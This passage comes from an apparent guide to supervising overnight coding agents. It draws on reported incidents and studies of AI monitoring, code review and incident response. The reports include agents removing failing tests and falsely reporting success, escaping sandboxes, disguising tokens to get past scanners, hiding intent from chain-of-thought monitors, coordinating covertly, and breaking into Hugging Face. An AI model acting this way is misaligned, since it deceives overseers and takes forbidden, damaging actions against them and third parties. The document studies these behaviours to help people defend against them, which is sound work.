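The hardest problem for a supervisor is a series of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose one of the refund agents reads the test settings, copies them to its temporary folder, removes two failing tests from the copy and runs the suite with it. The agent then reports that all the tests pass. The sandbox permits the four steps before that report, and none of them would break a fixed rule or give Codex's reviewer a reason to object.

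### OpenAI's July 2026 report

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored its use, and the monitoring revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed.

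In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, and earlier models had given up when it blocked them. This model spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published the result.

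OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Publishing a faster training method did little harm, but an agent that published a company's private code in the same way would do irreversible damage. The contest's instructions had the effect of a prompt injection, although no attacker was involved.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's server. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model disguised the token and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was disguising the token to get past the scanner.

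OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that a model that did better on these also behaved more safely in real use.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this in long runs.
3. It built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including what the monitor had done.

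OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

OpenAI didn't publish how many cases it replayed, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It replayed situations it already knew about and had built the safeguards in response to failures like these, so new kinds of failure could be harder to catch. A replayed run also doesn't always repeat the original mistake, which makes the comparison less exact.

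The "low severity" label is OpenAI's own judgment, and it is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model couldn't get its commands to finish and issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. In another case, the model searched through other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

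*openai shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the report, credits OpenAI for the pause but warns that a company that keeps patching individual failures without finding the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Of the four changes, training the model to remember its instructions comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. A monitor only limits the damage after something has gone wrong, but an operator who can't retrain the model has to depend on such measures.

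### How whole-run monitoring works

A whole-run monitor is a separate model that reads the run so far and judges what the agent's actions are leading to. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or doing something the user has ruled out. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to let it continue. In the test-settings example, a monitor that had read all four steps would have a fair chance of detecting that the agent had removed the failing tests itself.

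How often to run the monitor depends partly on false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly pauses a run in 0.5% of its checks, and the shop has four runs of 80 steps each. If it checks after every step, the chance of at least one false alarm overnight is 1 − 0.995³²⁰, or 80%. If it checks after every ten steps, the chance is 15%, but an agent may take up to ten harmful steps before the next check. Less frequent checks are acceptable for the refund job because the sandbox limits what an agent can do in ten steps, but they would be a poor choice for an agent with access to a live system.

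Reading an 80-step run after every ten steps has a modest cost of about $0.86 at the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, compared with $3.97 for the run itself.

**OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's agents.** In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the users or developers intend. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups that the system didn't yet cover. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor caught.

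The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. After being asked "What is the time" hundreds of times, one agent began replying with prompt injections, including an instruction to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this agent was extremely confused and not making a serious attempt. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming (an agent secretly pursuing its own goal) or sandbagging (an agent deliberately performing below its ability).

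Some readers objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to watch itself. If the model started to scheme, the copy monitoring it might not report the scheming. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it. But he argued that the strongest models should still do most of the monitoring for now, since the main problem was agents obsessed with completing their task. OpenAI also checked every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

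The reply is convincing for overeager agents, because a monitor has no task of its own to finish, but less convincing for mistakes that models share. A monitor may accept a justification that it would have given itself, and an older model from the same developer may miss the same mistakes. An operator who buys models from outside can get a more independent check by choosing a monitor from a different developer than the agent's.

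Another reader pointed out that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported, but that this was a weak test because nobody had designed those cases to escape detection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later, harder test, in which outsiders spent three weeks on the system as it stood in July and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

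OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring the company had by late October: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. An activation probe is a small detector that reads the numbers inside a model while it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that such probes can detect reward hacking as it happens. This is Goodfire's own result, and the company sells tools for studying models. Probes need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API cannot use them.

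OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November the company arranged for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from the inside. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose claims for such assessors to test, including that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that they are trustworthy. A team can easily check the first claim by comparing the list of last night's runs with the list of runs the monitor read.

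The shop should also test the monitor on long runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and no one could have predicted the drop from their short-session results. Other monitors still did well on long sessions, so the average of all seven doesn't describe any of them. The shop can run this test on its own records by taking a finished 80-step run, inserting a few bad steps at different points and counting how many the monitor finds.

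### Whether the agent's reasoning stays readable

Much of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. To solve a complicated problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too.

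OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) showed that a monitor can detect far more cheating when it reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The researchers gave a reasoning model partly finished code and told it to make all the tests pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, with a simple prompt. Reading the reasoning helped because the agent often stated its plan outright, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

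The researchers then tried to train the cheating away by lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated somewhat less, but the monitor now missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the agent had learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. In one case, the agent discussed possible causes of a bug in its reasoning, then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing. The cheating was obvious in the edit, but in this part of the study the monitor could read only the reasoning. OpenAI advised developers not to train strongly on what a model writes in its chain of thought.

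That advice has proved hard to follow. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of readability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) tested monitoring more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some changed one thing in the model's situation and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the answer changed. Others checked whether a monitor could identify which of a problem's few possible solutions the model had used, or predict a measurable outcome such as cheating. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor,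 and two of OpenAI's large training runs did little harm to monitorability.

That study also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computation and gives slightly worse results, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It may be worthwhile when a job can run all night. Asking the agent follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, mostly because the model's reasoning about the question revealed more than its answers to the user.

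Models' reasoning has become harder to monitor since then. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects the developers' own statements. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but considers its reasoning still legible and informative.

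Press reports, which OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, attributed Astra's change to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

OpenAI's own research suggests that this will be difficult. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain designs, were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Training by reward, and training on text from other models, could make a model better at controlling its written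 reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The findings also weaken OpenAI's argument in March that, because models seemed unable to control their reasoning, its monitors would probably notice an agent planning to evade them.

Monitoring the chain of thought is still useful. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running. But a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was in 2025, especially with a model like Astra.

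Codex users see only a summary of the reasoning, so the shop's monitor has to work mainly from commands, output and the agent's messages. Some models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, show their full reasoning, which is an advantage for unattended work.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Besides timing unaided stretches of work, the study shows how people supervise:

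| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs without manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems likely, but experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. People made 32% of interruptions to supply technical context or correct a mistake, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

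Agents get less human supervision on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's service for developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified those with no human involvement. Only about 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and 11% to seek approval. These questions are a useful safeguard during the day, but at 11 p.m. each one could leave an agent idle until morning. The shop should answer the predictable ones in advance. It could tell the agents to choose the approach that changes the fewest files, and warn them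 that nobody will supply passwords.

These figures all cover people who were at the keyboard at least some of the time, so they show little about overnight runs. Later data have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 and reports that people now use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but this doesn't measure how long the agent works alone.

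### What official guidance recommends

Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and says the priority should be that people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its study of tired testers supports the advice.

The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026 defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The possible harm grows with the agent's access and what is at stake, so an agent that can reach customers' money needs much closer supervision than one in a sealed microVM.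 AISI also acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could become less effective.

### A supervision plan for the refund job

The refund job is small, but the same plan would suit a longer job if the limits were raised. The last column gives the evidence for each part of the plan.

| Part | Setting for the refund job | Evidence |
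|---|---|---|
| Written permissions | Change only bundle refunds and add tests for them; no new packages, edits to existing tests or searches of other branches | Tested: a sentence about scope greatly reduced forbidden actions |
| Stopping conditions | Stop and save a question if a test contradicts the request, the job needs something outside the sandbox, or the same test still fails after five edits | Partly tested: letting agents flag a faulty task reduced cheating in some models. The limit of five is a proposal |
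| Time limit | 80 steps or three hours for each run | Indirect: failed runs tend to be longer |
| Money limit | $5 for each run and $20 in total, including the monitor | Proposed |
| Checkpoints | Save the files, history and patch every 20 steps, and run the 400 tests | Proposed, though the tools exist |
| Progress report | At each checkpoint: files changed, tests passed, money spent and open questions | Proposed |
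| Logs | The request, every command and its output, the agent's stated reasons and every blocked action | OpenAI uses such logs, but hasn't published a measured benefit |
| Whole-run monitor | A model from another developer reads each run every ten steps and can pause it | Replays at OpenAI, with no published detection rate |
| Person in charge | The engineer, with a named colleague as a substitute | Company practice and common sense |

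**Limits.** The harness should enforce the time and money limits, because an agent that loses track of its instructions may also lose track of its budget. The $5 limit covers a full 80-step run and its monitor. At two minutes a step, that run takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, well under the microVM's 10-hour limit, which is a backup in case the harness fails. When a run reaches a limit, the harness should save the work, and the decision about extending the run should wait until morning.

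**Checkpoints** let the engineer return to the last good state if an agent ruins a correct patch at step 70. Current products already have some of the features this needs. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists checkpointing and background sessions among Claude Code's features, and a goal mode in both Claude Code and Codex. A checkpoint is also a good time for the harness to repeat the written permissions in case the agent has forgotten them. This takes little effort, but nobody has measured how well it works on a job like this one.

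The harness should fill in as much of the progress report as it can. If the harness counted the passing tests using the original test settings, the report would expose the agent that removed two tests. The agent should add only what the harness can't measure, such as the agent's reasons for choosing an approach or what it is unsure about.

An ordinary security log shows that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to make a connection, but not why. Codex can export records of the user's request, approval decisions, the results of commands and the connections that its network proxy allowed or blocked. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, OpenAI has an AI system read these records and compare the event with what the user asked for. The security team then decides whether the event was expected, an innocent mistake or something to escalate.

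For the shop, such a log could show that an agent opened the code for single-mug refunds because a regression test had failed there, which is a good reason. The stated reason is useful evidence, but an agent can be wrong about its reasons or hide them. The harness should also store the log outside the microVM, where the agent can't edit it.

Somebody has to read these records, and they are long. Four runs of 80 steps contain about 640,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. One larger evaluation, analysed by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) in *Transect*, produced almost 13 million tokens. Their tool divides a run into phases, such as research or delegating work, and lets the reader check each interpretation against the original record. They warn that people can use a language model to analyse logs in many different ways, which can make the conclusions hard to reproduce. Such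 analysis can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face agents' records.

The engineer should begin with the four progress reports and any alerts, then read the full log only around steps that look odd. A random sample of ordinary steps is also worth reading, because otherwise the engineer will never see problems the monitor didn't flag.

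The person in charge needs a way to stop a run that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as shutting down its microVM from the host. The engineer should test this before going home. If the monitor pauses a run at 2 a.m., the run should stay paused until a person has looked at it. For the refund job, the review can wait until morning, because the other three runs continue and a paused agent in a sealed microVM can't do harm. If an agent has access to a live system, someone has to be awake and ready to respond for as long as it runs.

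## Reviewing the chosen change before it is merged

The shop's engineer now has one patch, A, that has passed every test, but tests only show how code behaves on inputs that somebody thought to try. Before the patch is merged, a reviewer still has to confirm that it does what the request meant, fits the service's design, adds no security weakness and will make sense to whoever has to change it later.

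### How often maintainers refuse patches that pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project, would accept agents' work. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 agent patches for old bugs from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

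METR adjusted that estimate for inconsistent reviewers. It included 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scores a model at 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches. The maintainers rejected some patches over style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug, even though they had passed the tests.

Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

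Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what would make them refuse a patch. A patch that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score that also counts lesser criteria such as readability.

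In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, its code sent the first through the new function and the rest directly to the screen. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the difference. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

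Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of the criteria check thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes it in a neighbouring one. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

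The 49.1% is an average score in which a refused patch counts as zero and an acceptable one as anything up to 100%, so it isn't the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Fable must therefore have met every blocking criterion in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and may have failed at least one of those criteria in up to about half. At the highest effort setting, a task cost $44.70 on average, and Fable scored lower than at a cheaper setting.

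Human review is also imperfect. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found cases that the merged change had missed. In one project, an agent found a security hole that the maintainers learned about from Cognition.

### A procedure, applied to the refund patch

The reviewer should be a colleague of the engineer if possible, because the engineer wrote the request and may share its blind spots.

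1. Read the request first and note which parts of the code a good fix would touch. Then compare every edit with the request, looking for changes nobody asked for and requested changes that are missing.
2. Search the repository for other places with the same fault.
3. Check each claim in the agent's final message against the log. There should be a command and an output to support it, from after the last edit.
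4. Inspect changed tests, settings, scripts and new packages, and run each new test on the old code to confirm that it fails there.
5. Ask how the change could go wrong in use: who can trigger it, what happens if a request arrives twice, and whether it exposes private data.
6. Judge whether a colleague could maintain it. Does it use the project's existing functions and conventions, or add a second way of doing the same thing?
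7. Combine the patch with the latest shared code, which colleagues may have changed overnight, and rerun all the checks in a clean sandbox.

The first step also catches work that nobody wanted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by reason. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, while 31% were rejected for what they proposed, such as a duplicate of existing work or an unwanted feature.

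Step 4 matters even for changes that look well tested. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 did so under the study's main test, and nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. For 17 of the 28 fixes that had tests to check, those tests also passed on the old code.

The colleague finds that patch A's edits match the request, with one changed function, one new test and no new packages. The new test fails on the old code with $9.99, as it should. The agent reported that all 401 tests pass, but the colleague sees in the log that it tidied the function after that test run, so its claim was true of an earlier version. This did no harm because the engineer's own tests covered the final version.

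The search in step 2 finds another copy of the old formula in the screen that customer-service staff use for phone refunds, so a customer who calls would still lose a cent. The hidden test of 9,901 prices missed this because it checked only refunds made through the website.

Step 5 reveals another problem. Patch A refunds whatever remains of the price for the last mug, so the code has to know which mug is last. If the second and third returns arrive at the same moment, the code finds only one earlier refund for each, treats neither as the last, and refunds $3.33 for both. The total is $9.99 again. The tests missed this because they all returned the mugs one after another.

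The colleague sends the patch back, asking that the staff screen call the corrected function and that the order be locked while the service calculates a refund. The revised patch has to go through all the tests again, plus a new one with simultaneous returns. The colleague should also read the revision instead of relying on a comment marked "resolved". *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the fault are three different outcomes.

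### Automated code review

A model can do a first reading before a person spends any time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. They chose to have it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that keeps wasting their time. A warning is worth showing if this sum is positive:

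P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would cost the shop $100, checking a warning takes $20 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $10 of damage by making people trust the tool less. A warning with a 60% chance of being right is worth $60 − $20 − $4, or $36. One with a 20% chance is worth −$8, so the reviewer should not report it. But if the bug would cost $1,000, as one in a payment service could, the 20% warning is worth $172. The shop should therefore ask for more warnings on payment code than on its marketing pages. Codex allows this through instructions in AGENTS.md.

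Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines. Given only those lines, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines of patch A could not have found the staff screen.

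OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud service wrote entirely on its own. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. An author may also make an unnecessary change, often with Codex's help. OpenAI says fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no number. It also warns that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

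### Should a model review its own family's code?

The Codex reviewer and the Codex agent are the same underlying model, so a misunderstanding that produced a bug could also hide it from the reviewer. OpenAI has some evidence of this from tests that gave the reviewer code with known bugs and varied its thinking budget. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing the budget lowered its performance more on Codex's code.

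Shared blind spots would explain that result, but so would differences in the bugs, since people and agents work on different tasks. The test also used only bugs that an earlier model had reported and people had confirmed, so it could not include a bug that every model in the family overlooks. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was still similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure whether a model was learning to avoid its own checks.

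The same model is still worth using as a first reviewer, because finding a fault in a patch takes much less computation than writing the patch, and the reviewer starts without the author's long history of failed attempts. But its approval shouldn't be the only one required. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) warns that letting one entity both write and merge a change limits independent oversight, and suggests requiring approval from a third party, which for the refund patch should be a person. If a company lets a model approve minor changes alone, that model should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the change, like the monitor that watches the run.

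### Review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton found that review had become the bottleneck, which fits what large companies report. At Meta, the number of significant lines in a typical human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, mostly because of agents. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines, and a reviewer with the same hours has about a third of the time for each line. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

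Some open-source maintainers have reacted by reading less. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found maintainers closing pull requests and giving no reason except that they looked AI-generated. A company can't dismiss its own agents' work that way, and its reviewers are tempted instead to approve changes without reading them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was rising while the number of human review comments per line was falling. Better code could explain part of that decline, but probably not all of it.

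A team that stops reading its code also loses the ability to review it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help became worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If the shop's engineers barely look at their code either, nobody will remember that the staff screen has its own refund formula.

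### Remedies and their measured effects

Smaller changes are easier to read, and *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* advises maintainers to give agents smaller tasks. The advice is sensible, but it is more a recommendation than a measured result. Splitting a task can also hide problems that appear only when the pieces are combined, so someone should still read the whole change.

The approach with the best data is to vary review by level of risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which merges some changes without a human reader. A change must come from an approved source and get a low score from a model that predicts production incidents. A reviewing model must also place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code. The change must then pass the usual automated checks. A recurring agent job qualifies only after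 60 days without causing an incident, and only if people have reversed or rejected few of its changes.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed its changes a third as often as others, and its changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Most of this difference can't be credited to the review, because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Meta gives an example in which its risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, regardless of who reviewed them.

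The gain in speed is more believable, with median review time down 35%. Adams and colleagues also say that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The evidence supports automating the easy cases to free people for the hard ones. The shop could let documentation corrections merge after an automated review, and require careful human review of any change to code that moves money.

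**Protected branches** enforce such rules. A protected branch is a line of development, usually the main shared code, where the hosting service blocks any change that hasn't met set conditions, such as passing tests and approval from someone other than the author. The shop's agents should be able to open a pull request but not approve one, merge one or edit these conditions. This reliably stops an agent from merging its own patch, but someone could still approve the patch without reading it.

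Naming an owner for a change gives someone a reason to review it carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more. The experiment long predates coding agents, so the size of the effect here is unknown. Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed the work and accepted its results should answer for all of it, however much of it AI wrote. Independent auditors would pick some contributions and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't explain a contribution, work on it would stop.

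A small company can do a five-minute version before each important merge. The shop's engineer, who owns the refund patch, should be able to tell the colleague why the refund for the third mug is $3.34, what happens when two returns arrive together, and how to undo the change.

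## Stopping and investigating a run that has crossed its limits

Suppose the shop's engineer arrives in the morning to find that the monitor paused one of the four runs at 2 a.m. because the agent was trying a password it had found in an old test file. If the engineer just deletes the file and restarts the run to get on with the refund bug, the agent may cross its limits another way. In July 2026, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its agents two days later, and within a week the agents had broken into another company.

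### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its internal systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Unlike in ordinary coding, models taking ExploitGym are told to pursue advanced exploitation, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it had also left off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

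The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got past the network isolation and coordinated through a shared service that supplied software packages. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
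| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to an ExploitGym run that is using the service for messages. They advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity crashes the service, OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
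| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

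### Recognising the signs

The first signs came in May, during ordinary tasks. One agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, and another needed a protein database file it couldn't get. OpenAI hadn't meant to make either task impossible. Both agents looked for a workaround, and the first tried to get internet access but failed. An operator should treat a failed attempt like this as a warning, however harmless the task.

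For the shop, the signs would include:

- an attempt to reach a blocked address or use a password that nobody gave the agent;
- files or messages that seem to be meant for another run;
- changes to the agent's own log or limits;
- work that has nothing to do with the request;
- unexplained load on a service that several runs share.

OpenAI had noticed several such signs, but the people who needed the information didn't have it. One team saw the messages in late May, and on-call staff found them again on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Agents first reached the internet through the service 46 days before the break-in. A small company can reduce this risk by keeping a single list of odd behaviour and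 having whoever handles the next alert read it first.

### Pausing the run and related runs

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

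The rule also makes uncertainty a reason to pause. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing is usually worth the cost. Suppose a pause costs the shop $5 of computing and $40 of the engineer's time, while a leaked payment key would cost $50,000. If pausing would prevent the leak, it is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real (45/50,000).

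OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, which is still a long time, since an agent could run for a full hour before anyone pauses it. OpenAI is working on tools that stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. The shop's monitor can already pause a run by itself.

The shop should also pause every run that shares a service or credential with the suspicious one, or that started from the same snapshot. If the model may be the cause, the shop should pause every run that uses it. Pausing all of these runs is harder without a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

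### Revoking credentials

The engineer should cancel each password or token at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the sandbox leaves any copies working. The engineer should also cancel any that the agent might have found or created. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made for themselves.

Cleaning up also protects later runs. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. If the shop's agents share a package store, the engineer should rebuild it from a trusted copy. A fresh microVM won't help if it connects to a store that still holds such keys.

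### Preserving the logs

Before rebuilding or deleting anything, the engineer should save a snapshot of the paused machine, the agent's full history, the monitor's alerts and the network records. The engineer should also save the exact model version, the instructions and the sandbox settings, because investigators may want to repeat the run. The copies should be stored where no agent has write access.

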